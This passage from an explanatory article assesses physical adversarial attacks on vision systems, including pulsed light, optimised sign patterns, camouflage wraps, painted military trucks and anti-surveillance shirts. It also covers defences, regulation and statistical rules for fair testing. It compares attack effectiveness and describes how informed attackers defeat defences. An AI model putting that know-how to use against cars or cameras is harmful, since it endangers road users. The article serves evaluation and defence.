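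Domeke and colleagues also tested the light on a stationary car with a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs the open driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They used a 2-watt source 3 metres away. The part of the image containing a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames, and the display stopped showing the planned path. The light was off in the comparison runs, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the pulses from ordinary glare. The effect is also not entirely specific to HDR, because 27% to 30% of frames from a camera without HDR darkened severely too.

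The attack needs a clear line of sight and works best at night. In simulation, a 12-watt source changed the image by less than about 8% in daylight, even at the closest distances, and at night the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in three-quarters of a second. The light is therefore a better alternative to a printed pattern against a fixed camera than against a moving car. It also has an advantage in the dark, where printed vehicle camouflage was less effective.

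| Method | What the attacker needs | Can it be left unattended? | Would people notice? | Result on real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag over a sign | A bag | Yes | Yes, once they look for the sign | Hides the sign from any camera |
| Repeating stripes | A simple pattern, printed or projected | Yes, if printed | Yes, though it may look harmless | Emergency braking in a driving test |
| Tape on a sensor | Contact with the vehicle | Yes | Only if they check the sensor | Presented for cameras and lidar |
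| Pulsed light | A suitable light and line of sight | Possibly | Yes, especially at night | Darkened two of seven cameras almost completely in many frames |
| Optimised pattern on a sign | Modelling skill, a surrogate and a printer | Yes | Usually | Hid a sign in 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars |
| Optimised umbrella | The same, plus someone to hold it | No | Yes | Drew in two small drones to arm's reach in 60% and 80% of flights |

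The last column shows that an attacker can often cause a perception failure without optimising anything. It does not rank the methods, because the tests had different goals.

### Rating the effort with a car-industry standard

Carmakers can already compare attacks of this kind using a method in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The method rates an attack by the time, expertise, product knowledge and equipment it requires, and by the window of opportunity. An annex gives example scores, in which more points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

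The table applies those example scores to three ways of making a car miss a stop sign. The second column is for an attacker who rebuilds published attacks and tests them on a rented car, as Wang and colleagues did. The third is for an attacker who has to develop a new pattern because every published one fails. The level in each row is a judgement, and another assessor might choose differently.

| Factor | Bag over the sign | Published pattern | New pattern |
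|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Low |

The bag and the published pattern fall in the same band, although the pattern takes an expert several weeks and the bag takes a minute. The method rates each attack separately to show manufacturers what they may have to withstand, not to predict which attack someone will choose. The gap between the two scores, 1 and 11, matters more for that prediction than the shared band.

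The totals also assume that the attack eventually works. In the car test, no published pattern worked against four of the five functions, so the second column applies only to the fifth. The third column applies to the other four, and its total differs from the second column's only because of the time estimate. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a new pattern. If someone released a tool that could do it in a month, the third total would fall from 24 to 11. If the attacker needed the manufacturer's confidential model files, it would rise by 7 points to 31, a rating of very low.

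Scores like these favour the sceptics, but only where a bag would achieve the attacker's purpose.

### Painted trucks and other uses in war

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The markings are apparently meant to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones that hunt supply trucks far behind the front.

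Unfamiliar paint could work without any optimisation. A detector learns what trucks look like from labelled pictures, and Russian trucks are usually painted in similar colours. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, who explained that zebra stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the training images. The article also describes aircraft outlines that Russian forces painted on the ground at military sites as decoys. Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

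All of these are ordinary paint, objects and decoys. Newdick calls the truck paint "extemporized", and neither his article nor the one in Euromaidan Press mentions anyone computing the pattern against a model. If nobody did, then an attacker with a state's resources, a strong motive and no access to the target model chose the simple method, as Gilmer and colleagues and RAND would have predicted.

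Russia's use of striped paint on trucks in Ukraine is weak evidence that paint works better than a 3D adversarial attack. An army in a hurry may use paint because it is available, without comparing it with other methods. Nobody has published a count of how often drones miss striped trucks compared with plain ones. A Russian blogger who reported the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint was quick and cheap but would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera.

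The paint makes a truck far more conspicuous to human eyes, as Newdick notes, a drawback that a bag over a sign doesn't have. It therefore helps only where no person is watching. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, says a human always authorises a strike, but the paint could still help if it kept the software from pointing out the truck to that person. An optimised pattern would have the same drawback unless its designers made it look like normal camouflage.

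Research gives little basis for comparing adversarial patterns with ordinary bold ones, because the tests on the full-size Audi and the Toyota didn't include a car with an ordinary bold pattern.

### How much a lack of reports would prove

Public records of attacks on AI, such as ATLAS, mix real incidents with exercises. ATLAS is a catalogue of attack methods and case studies kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government. In one exercise, MITRE's own testers used a surrogate model and EOT to design a physical patch that fooled a commercial face-identification service. This confirms that specialists could do it, but the testers had permission and were not criminals.

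The same catalogue includes a real fraud in which criminals replaced the camera's picture instead of putting a patterned object in front of the camera. The criminals, in China, bought photographs of people's faces, turned them into moving images and used modified phones to feed these to a tax authority's face-recognition system. They used the access to issue false invoices worth about $77 million.

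None of the wartime cases is a confirmed use of an optimised pattern either. How far the lack of a confirmed case counts against the threat depends on how often an attack would come to light. If $k$ attacks have taken place and each has a probability $r$ of becoming publicly known as an attack, the chance that none is known is

$$(1-r)^k$$

If half of all attacks came to light, there would be less than a 5% chance that five attacks had all stayed hidden. If only one in a hundred came to light, there could have been almost 300 attacks before that chance fell below 5%.

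The value of $r$ probably differs a lot between attacks. An unread plate triggers no alert, so the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, is unlikely to record a driver whose patterned frame works. A drone operator who loses a drone may never learn why. Armies have reasons to keep their successes and losses secret.

If a driverless car hits something, investigators can examine its recorded video, and a patterned object may still be at the scene. Repeated braking at one spot would also be noticeable in the company's data, although the company might attribute it to an ordinary fault. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that optimised objects are not causing many serious crashes, but almost no evidence about covert attempts to avoid cameras.

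### People who want privacy

The people most likely to be already using optimised patterns are not trying to hurt anyone. In September 2026, the journalist Jason Koebler held up a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert in front of a camera running a YOLO detector. Koebler (2026) reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that the box labelled "PERSON" vanished whenever the shirt was in front of him and came back when he took it away. Weckert had started with a random pattern and altered it step by step until YOLO's confidence score for a person fell.

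Koebler tested the shirt on one camera, from the front, and held it up instead of wearing it. He doesn't mention comparing it with an ordinary shirt, which would also have covered much of his body if held up. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at the Kottbusser Tor underground station in Berlin, but he says he can't promise that it works on them because the police won't disclose their software.

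Bill Swearingen, whose pattern covered the Toyota, also sells clothing. The Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* reports that his Kickstarter campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August 2026. The money shows that people want such clothes, but not that the clothes work, since a buyer who walks past a camera can't tell whether it detected them.

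Someone who wants to walk through a station without software registering a person has few cheap and lawful alternatives to a patterned shirt. A mask may defeat face recognition, but a detector still finds a masked person, and covering the camera may be a crime. A conspicuous pattern is no drawback if the wearer means it as a protest, and Weckert wants his shirts to teach people about surveillance as well as help them avoid it. Partial success may be enough for such a wearer, whereas a saboteur needs the attack to work at a particular moment. The main danger is to wearers who trust the shirt and take risks because of it.

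Drivers have less freedom, because the law requires a car to display a readable plate. The researchers who designed the patterned plate frame saw legality as its advantage over a cover, but whether it is legal depends on the place. California forbids frames or borders that make a plate harder for police electronic devices to recognize. Florida forbids material on or around a plate that interferes with recording any of the plate's details. A frame that fools only software could break either rule, even if people can still read the plate.

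Such a rule may be hard to enforce, because an officer who can spot a covered plate can't tell by eye whether a colourful frame confuses a plate reader. Proving that it does would mean testing the frame on the reader in light similar to that on the road, since the frame's effect in the study depended on the light.

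## Whether defences and model updates remove the effect

Police may be unable to quickly recognise a pattern that fools a plate reader, but the manufacturer can change the reader's software. Researchers have proposed many defences, and several work well against patterns that were designed without considering those defences. A harder test uses an informed attacker, who knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat it.

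### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the pictures a model learns from. At each step, the program looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

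Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the error, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the program may try. A model trained on one kind of change may gain little protection against another.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector on images that combined small patches, placed where the detector was most sensitive, with faint noise over the whole picture. They tested it on two adversarial clothing textures that cover a person from every side, each designed with full knowledge of the trained detector and rendered on a 3D figure. The detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60.2 and 56.4 on the two textures, compared with 92.5 for ordinary clothes in the same scenes. Without the training it was 0.2 and 0.3, and with training on patches alone it was only 1.6 and 0.8.

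Adversarial training reduced precision on a standard set of ordinary photographs only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4, and took 44 hours on eight graphics processors. It doesn't slow the detector in use, because it changes only the detector's parameters. But the protection varied between detectors. A second design scored 55.1 and 26.0 on the two textures, and a third scored 16.8 and 56.8.

Li and colleagues also ran their detector on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, and it found the wearers in most frames. Other researchers had made those clothes before the defence existed, so the videos don't show whether an attacker who knew about the defence could print clothes that defeat it.

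The same laboratory at Tsinghua University ran a physical test of that kind, using an older adversarially trained detector. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), two people wearing printed shirts and trousers turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows how often the detector missed them with seven of the nine defences tested.

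| Defence | Clothes designed without regard to defences | Clothes designed with defences in mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Masking areas of unusually varied pixels (IDBD) | 25% | 70% |
| Smoothing sharp changes in the image (LGS) | 28% | 83% |
| Adding a protective border to the image (UDF) | 73% | 81% |
| Masking and repainting suspicious areas (Jedi) | 79% | 88% |
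| Limiting strong signals inside the network (FNC) | 95% | 98% |
| Locating patches with a second network (NAPGuard) | 96% | 96% |

Another set of clothes, designed against the adversarially trained detector, fooled it in 77% of frames. The jump from 5% gives some support to RAND's advice to keep models secret. It also means a defence can look excellent if researchers never test it against an informed attacker.

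The results also depend on the strength of the test texture. With the older training method, precision was 30.5 and 39.6 against the two textures in Li and colleagues' test, but only 6.0 against the texture that Zhang, Hu and colleagues used in simulation. A stronger texture might therefore also reduce the newer detector's scores.

### Finding and masking the pattern

A masking defence searches the image for a suspicious area and blurs or blanks it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, most of them of this type, on 94,000 images containing flat patches. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7 across 11 detectors. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image, during which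 a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres.

The researchers also photographed 30 printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where a flat patch is most visible. PAD did worse than several others in these photographs because it often mistook people for patches. Informed attackers evaded many of the defences, though defences that used complex or partly random models were more resistant.

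A defence that works for detecting people may be useless for detecting road signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that NutNet partly countered its attack but cut detection of ordinary signs to 4%, so a car using it would miss nearly every sign even without an attack. NAPGuard left detection of ordinary signs at 97% but seemed to give the weakest protection.

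Masking has done particularly badly against patterns that cover a whole object. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that mask patches, filter the network's signals or otherwise treat the image, using informed attackers and the two all-round clothing textures. No defence kept average precision above 6. Even a perfect mask would hide most of the person along with the patterned garment.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, therefore combined masking with adversarial training. Their program separates the image into bands of fine and coarse detail and blurs areas where the contrast in any band is unusually strong. An adversarially trained detector then deals with fainter patterns that the mask leaves behind. Against informed attackers using patches and all-round textures, the combination improved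 average precision by more than 21 points over earlier defences, though those defences were weak.

Certified defences instead offer a mathematical guarantee that holds even against an informed attacker. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single patch, two of them scored between 68 and 72, compared with 86 to 87 for NutNet. The guarantee also applies only when the number and size of the patches are limited, so it offers little assurance against a car or a person covered in a pattern.

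### Checking across frames, viewpoints and sensors

An attacker can't easily prepare for a detector that keeps changing. For each frame, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of a detector and combines their outputs. The paper's informed attacker knows everything except those random numbers. Running ten versions on a small onboard computer cut the detector's speed from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. At 30 mph, a car would move 2.5 metres between frames instead of 20 centimetres.

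A separate mode avoids this delay by normally running one detector and switching on the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In simulated driving, this mode was fast enough for the car to stop at a stop sign with adversarial patches on it. The method also beat five other defences in tests that included printed patches. These results cover only patches that hide an object, so they don't show that the method protects against attacks that make a detector report an object that isn't there, or against objects covered entirely in an adversarial pattern.

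Sudden disappearances are a useful clue only if the pattern's effect comes and goes. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to keep a person undetected through long runs of frames from a high-mounted camera. It succeeded 74.8% of the time against YOLOv5 in physical tests. It also resisted NAPGuard and a model that combines information over time. The umbrella in *FlyTrap* was also designed with checks on consistency over time and space in mind.

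*AD$^2$* proposes a program that compares overlapping pictures from three cameras and two successive moments. This comparison should work well for detecting interference with one camera's signal. A printed object is harder to detect this way because it is physically in the scene and appears where it should in each camera's picture. The program would have to identify something odd about the object's pattern or the detector's response to it.

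Moving the camera gives the defender more information, but moving it at random does not reliably stop viewpoint-robust attacks. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated face recognition. Random camera movement reduced the success rates of three attacks to between 4% and 8%, but a pattern designed for changing viewpoints still succeeded 77% of the time. A program trained to choose movements that would reduce its uncertainty, and to combine the resulting views, cut that pattern's success rate to 7%.

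In a separate simulated test with everyday 3D objects, informed attackers succeeded 29% of the time against this defence and 45% to 100% of the time against seven others. With this defence, accuracy on unaltered objects rose from 88.2% to 88.9%. A robot arm or drone might be able to use the defence if it has time for extra movements. A car has to decide whether to brake before it could view a stop sign from all sides, and a fixed camera can't move.

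Comparing sensors requires extra hardware on every machine, and an informed attacker can plan for it. The traffic cone that fooled both camera and lidar was designed to do so. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their striped patterns from misleading stereo cameras. They propose measuring how closely the matched parts of the two cameras' images resemble each other, and suppressing distance estimates that look unreliable.

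### Retraining on a captured pattern

A vision system's maker who obtains an adversarial pattern can train the model to recognise objects that carry it. Lyu and colleagues did this with their own car camouflage, using 500 simulated samples taken with different camera settings from those in the test. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 1, for five versions of the same detector.

| Version | Ordinary paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after retraining |
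|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Base, also trained to label map areas | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| Small, also trained to label map areas | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |

Retraining almost removed the effect on the base version, but the small version regained less than half of what it had lost. The test used the same camouflage as the retraining, so it measures how well a maker can defend against a known pattern. An informed attacker would design a new pattern against the retrained model.

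There is some evidence that retraining also helps against unfamiliar patterns. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on a large collection of flat patches, then tested them on two types left out of that collection. Against one of these types, retraining raised precision from 4 to 71 with one defence but only from 18 to 22 with another. Both types came from existing attacks, which were not designed to evade the retrained defences.

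### How quickly each side can respond

A pattern can't adapt once somebody has printed it and put it in place, so *AdvScene* treats a deployed patch as fixed. If the vision system's maker obtains the pattern, it might retrain the model on a few hundred images within hours, although checking that the new version hasn't become worse at something else takes longer. If the pattern is on a roadside object, removing the object may be quicker.

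The maker first has to notice the failure, and this can matter more than the speed of the update. Suppose it takes $n$ days to notice a pattern, $u$ days to update the affected machines and $g$ days for the attacker to make a replacement once the old pattern stops working. The share of the time during which the attacker has a working pattern is

$$\frac{n+u}{n+u+g}$$

In an invented example, the maker takes 30 days to notice an attack and 7 to update the model, and the attacker takes 3 to make a replacement pattern. The attacker then has a working pattern 92.5% of the time. Cutting the update to six hours lowers this only to 91%, but if the maker also notices the attack in one day, it falls to 29%. The formula assumes that the attacker can always make another working pattern, which a strong defence might prevent.

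Computing a new pattern can be quick. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor for their car camouflage, though printing it and covering the car would take more time. An attacker can also prepare several patterns in advance and keep the best one private. If they use it rarely, and only to avoid an alert, the vision system's maker may never obtain a picture to train on.

Many deployed systems don't get quick updates. Some carmakers send new software over the air, but other cars receive it only at a workshop, and a camera on a wall may run the same model for years. A routine update may not help if the new model wasn't trained on the adversarial pattern, because the pattern may transfer to it, as Lyu and colleagues' camouflage transferred to other models.

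### What the law asks of makers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly requires their makers, where appropriate, to take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The Act also requires testing, which under Article 9 may include tests in real-world conditions, but it doesn't require a test with a printed pattern or an adversarial object.

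These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act excludes purely military systems. It leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

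The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU and several other markets apply. It requires carmakers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test their protective measures, watch for attacks and respond within a reasonable time. The approval authority must also have a vehicle physically tested, but it doesn't have to include a misleading sign or object in the test. The regulation's list of threats deals mostly with networks, software and data. The entry closest to an adversarial object is the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

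A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any function that the authorities approved, and may need a new approval if it does. This protects drivers from careless updates but can delay fixes for weaknesses.

The EU requires road tests of the systems that tell drivers the speed limit, many of which read signs with a camera, but the tests use ordinary signs. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, the US road-safety regulator advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs and inputs that trigger false detections, but the guidance is voluntary.

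Fixed cameras come under a different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027. It will require makers of most connected products to deal with security vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. That could leave fewer cameras on old software. It is less clear whether a regulator would treat a detector's response to a patterned coat as a vulnerability that the maker has to fix.

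## What evidence would show that an attack works outside research

None of these rules requires a test with an adversarial object, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who choose the camera, distances, light and number of attempts. RAND complained in its military study that research on new attacks tends to leave out whether they are feasible or practical. Anyone deciding whether to fix a product therefore needs a way to judge how well a given result would hold outside the test conditions.

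### From a simulation to a real incident

Each step in the table removes one reason why a result might not hold on the street.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The pattern works over many controlled views | Printing, real light and real cameras |
| Printed object against an open model | The effect survives manufacture and photography | Whether it transfers to a product |
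| Printed object against a product's detector | It works on software that people actually use | Whether the machine then does anything wrong |
| Whole product acting in a closed loop | The error changes the machine's behaviour | Whether the result depends on the inventors' choices |
| Repeat by an independent team, in conditions the attacker did not choose | Other people get the same result | Whether anyone would use the attack |
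| Documented incident | Someone used it, and it worked | How often that happens |

In a closed loop, the machine's reaction changes what its camera sees next. The umbrella flights were closed-loop tests because the drones flew themselves. The tests on commercial cars came close, but a person drove while the researchers watched the dashboard. Closed-loop tests don't have to come after physical ones, since a simulated car can react to a patch that nobody has printed.

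Attacks are rarely retested independently on commercial products. In the clearest such test, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce FTE's reported success on a commercial car. Their reimplementation was probably not at fault, because it succeeded in 98.7% of white-box tests, compared with 98.8% in the original paper. The first car may have been easier to fool, or the first result may have been luck. Wang and colleagues say earlier teams had tried each attack only once. Their own success with car 2 is also hard to reproduce, because they have not named the car's model.

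To document an incident properly, investigators would need the object, the machine's recording, and a rerun in which the same software misreads the object with the pattern and reads it correctly without it. Otherwise, the pattern's presence at a crash could be a coincidence.

### How much an effect can shrink

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that even the early steps can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, they covered a full-size Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a pattern that its designers had optimised against YOLOv3, an open detector. They then ran other open detectors on 394 photographs of the car with and without the film, taken from all sides and from a rooftop. The table compares the results with those from simulation and a scale model. Each cell gives the share of cars the detector missed, without and then with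 the camouflage.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% to 59.5% | 31.6% to 19.8% | 3.9% to 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% to 63.2% | 39.7% to 47.3% | 4.7% to 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% to 63.3% | 32.8% to 62.8% | 0% to 2.5% |

Tests on the scale model poorly predicted how the camouflage would affect the real car. With YOLOv5, the camouflage seemed to make the model car easier to detect, but it made the real car somewhat harder to detect. With RT-DETR, a 30-point effect on the model car nearly vanished at full size.

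Some of this loss occurred because the team had to stretch a pattern designed for a different car and enlarge it from 1:24 scale, which distorted the pattern and blurred its detail. A wrap designed for the Peugeot might have done better, so the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on how well camouflage can work.

### Rules for a fair test

Before the first run, testers should write down the distances, angles, speeds and light levels they will cover, and what will count as a success. This stops them from later dropping views where the attack fails.

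Success must be defined carefully because an attack can appear to work if the test ends too early. The commercial cars displayed a speed limit only as they passed the sign. A tester who ended the run before then would have seen a blank dashboard and credited the pattern, although the dashboard would also have been blank with an ordinary sign.

The views should be evenly spread over the range the deployed camera covers. A car moving at a steady speed spends equal time on equal stretches of road, so evenly spaced distances represent the approach fairly. *AdvScene* uses "operational envelope" to mean the conditions in which a patch works, and reports success separately for each range of distance and angle.

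Testers should report the worst views as well as the average, but a bad result from one view may be due to chance. Suppose a pattern works 80% of the time from every position, and a tester takes three independent photographs from each of 36 positions. There is a 25% chance that at least one position shows three failures. Testers should therefore take more photographs from an apparent weak spot before concluding that the attack fails there.

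Tests should use full-size objects and vehicles travelling at normal speeds. The Peugeot example shows why size matters. Normal speeds would be safer on a closed test track than in the rooftop car park where Wang and colleagues had to drive at 5 mph.

An attack needs to be tested in several lighting conditions. Wang and colleagues used a light meter to keep every run between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which makes the runs comparable but leaves dusk untested. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17.0% of daytime pictures but only 7.6% of those taken from late afternoon to twilight.

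Tests of adversarial clothing also need a range of people, since a shirt hangs differently on different bodies. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed studies of adversarial clothing, hats and glasses, and examined what keeps researchers from more diverse and representative testing. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reported that some of the studies lacked thorough real-life tests or left out details needed to repeat them.

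Finally, researchers should publish their failed attempts. In Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap*, a researcher describes two failed disguises, one made of duct tape and one of cardboard squares. The cardboard wouldn't stay on or face the camera, and the simulation hadn't captured how objects bend and cast shadows on a body. The researcher used a completely different approach in the final paper.

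If failed tests go unpublished, a useless attack can appear to work. Suppose a camera misses 7% of ordinary cars, and ten teams each drive a car with a useless pattern past it once. The chance that at least one team sees a "success" is $1-0.93^{10}$, or 52%, and readers would see only the successes.

### Two controls

A test first needs the unmodified object as a control, because detectors sometimes miss ordinary objects too. Faster R-CNN missed the unwrapped Peugeot in 13.6% of pictures and the wrapped one in 10.4%. Without the first figure, the second could be mistaken for a modest success. The comparison is imperfect because Di and colleagues photographed the two versions about a week apart, in different light and from slightly different positions. Alternating between two otherwise identical cars, one wrapped and one not, on the same day would remove most of that doubt.

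They also took 26 pictures of the wrapped car from a drone. Detectors labelled it "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle", but the paper gives no labels for the unwrapped car from the same height, so the wrap may not have caused these errors. One of RAND's detectors often mistook a Jeep without any patch for a building from the air.

The second control is the same object under an equally large ordinary pattern. It separates the effect of the computed design from the effect of covering the object with something unusual. If $M$ is the share of runs in which the machine misses the object, then

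$$M_{adv}-M_{plain} = (M_{adv}-M_{ord}) + (M_{ord}-M_{plain})$$

where the labels stand for the adversarial pattern, the unmodified object and the ordinary pattern. The first bracket is what optimisation adds, and the second is what any bold covering does. In an invented example, a camera misses 5% of plain cars, 40% of cars in an ordinary bold wrap and 50% of cars in an adversarial one. The adversarial wrap looks 45 points better than nothing, but 35 of those points come from the covering.

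The ordinary pattern should use the same film as the adversarial one, cover the same area and have similar colours and contrast. Testers can make it by cutting the adversarial pattern into squares and shuffling them. Some of the adversarial effect might survive inside the squares, so they should also try an unrelated commercial design.

### The missing run with the Toyota

The table lists the Yaris tests that Carscoops described, alongside two comparisons needed to explain the result. Carscoops mentions neither comparison in its article on those tests or in its earlier report on the Def Con drive.

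| Body | Windows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | Clear | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
| Adversarial wrap | Clear | Detected |
| Adversarial wrap | Covered with the wrap | Camera did not trigger |
| Ordinary paint | Covered | None reported |
| Plain wrap | Covered with the plain wrap | None reported |

Only the windows changed between the second row and the third, so covering them may by itself explain why the camera stopped triggering. The Peugeot makes this plausible because, when detectors misread that car, its bare windows, wheels and headlights sometimes led them to report another type of vehicle instead of nothing. Alternatively, the camera may fail only when the car has both the pattern and covered windows.

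Eight passes on private ground could be enough to show a clear-cut difference. The team would drive past four times with each wrap, in random order. If the camera missed the adversarial wrap every time and caught the plain one every time, the chance of that exact split by luck would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight passes fail. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a 90% success rate versus 60%, would take roughly 25 to 30 passes with each wrap.

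Swearingen's project reportedly uses a control of this kind for clothing. According to *DarkCogswell*, a post on the amateur-radio blog hamradio.my, the project subtracts the result for a solid black garment of the same area and reports the result from the worst camera angle. It also scores each pattern on people who played no part in its design. The black garment shows how much of the effect comes from covering the body, but not whether any bold print would work as well.

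According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the project's system makes new patterns every minute and keeps adjusting them against detection software. A pattern selected this way will score well on the same software, so a detector that played no part in the selection gives a fairer test.

### How many runs are enough

Three successes in three runs look convincing, but an attack that works much less than always could produce them. If all $n$ independent runs succeed, the lowest true success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence (one-sided) is

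$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack succeeds in all $n$ independent runs, its lowest plausible success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, because at any lower rate a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. If every run fails, the highest plausible rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

| Independent runs | If all succeed, the true rate is above about | If none succeeds, it is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
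| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |

A single drive past a camera is therefore compatible with almost any success rate. In the car test, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations, but each of those results, taken alone, is compatible with a success rate of up to about 63%.

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack works at least 90% of the time takes 29 successes in 29 runs. An attack that works exactly 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of passing that test, which is below the 5% limit, but a 5.2% chance of succeeding in all of 28 runs. A test that allows one failure needs 46 runs, and one that allows two needs 61, provided the testers fix the number of runs in advance.

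The 37% bound also assumes that the testers picked the combination beforehand. If all 30 combinations in the car test had a true rate of 37%, one or two would score three out of three by chance. The lack of mixed results elsewhere makes luck a poor explanation for car 2, but a confirmation should still exclude the first three runs, because those combinations were chosen based on them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical test of each combination might take more than 30 attempts, which was more than they could manage. Testing all 30 combinations 30 times each would take 900 runs, ten times as many as they did. At five minutes a run and three hours of suitable light a day, that would take 25 afternoons. Retesting only the two successful combinations would take 58 runs, or less than two afternoons.

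Two afternoons would not make 58 independent runs, though. Runs on the same day share the weather, the print and the position of the sign. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ the number per day and $\rho$ the correlation between runs on the same day. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 29 runs in one afternoon are worth about two independent ones, while 30 runs spread over ten days are worth 15. For the same reason, the photographs of the Peugeot are not 394 separate tests, because they show one car with one wrap.

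### Findings that would change minds

People who doubt that the attacks work on real products should change their minds if an independent team fooled a commercial product with a full-size object in 29 out of 29 runs. The team would have to fix the viewing range in advance and spread the runs over different days. The product would have to act on the error by itself, and the object's designers should have had no access to the product's parameters.

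A success rate would not answer Gilmer and colleagues, who doubt that an attacker would bother, but the second control is directly relevant to their objection. If an ordinary bold pattern worked as well as the optimised one, they would be right that the optimisation was unnecessary, even if the object was dangerous. If the ordinary pattern failed and no easier method achieved the same goal, an attacker would have a reason to choose the harder one. A documented case of an attacker doing so would be even stronger evidence.

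A few failed attacks are weak evidence that the threat is impractical. If an attack fails in all 29 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a success. Even a 1% rate would mean about ten errors a day if 1,000 driverless cars passed a roadside object daily. Failed tests also cover only the patterns that someone tried.

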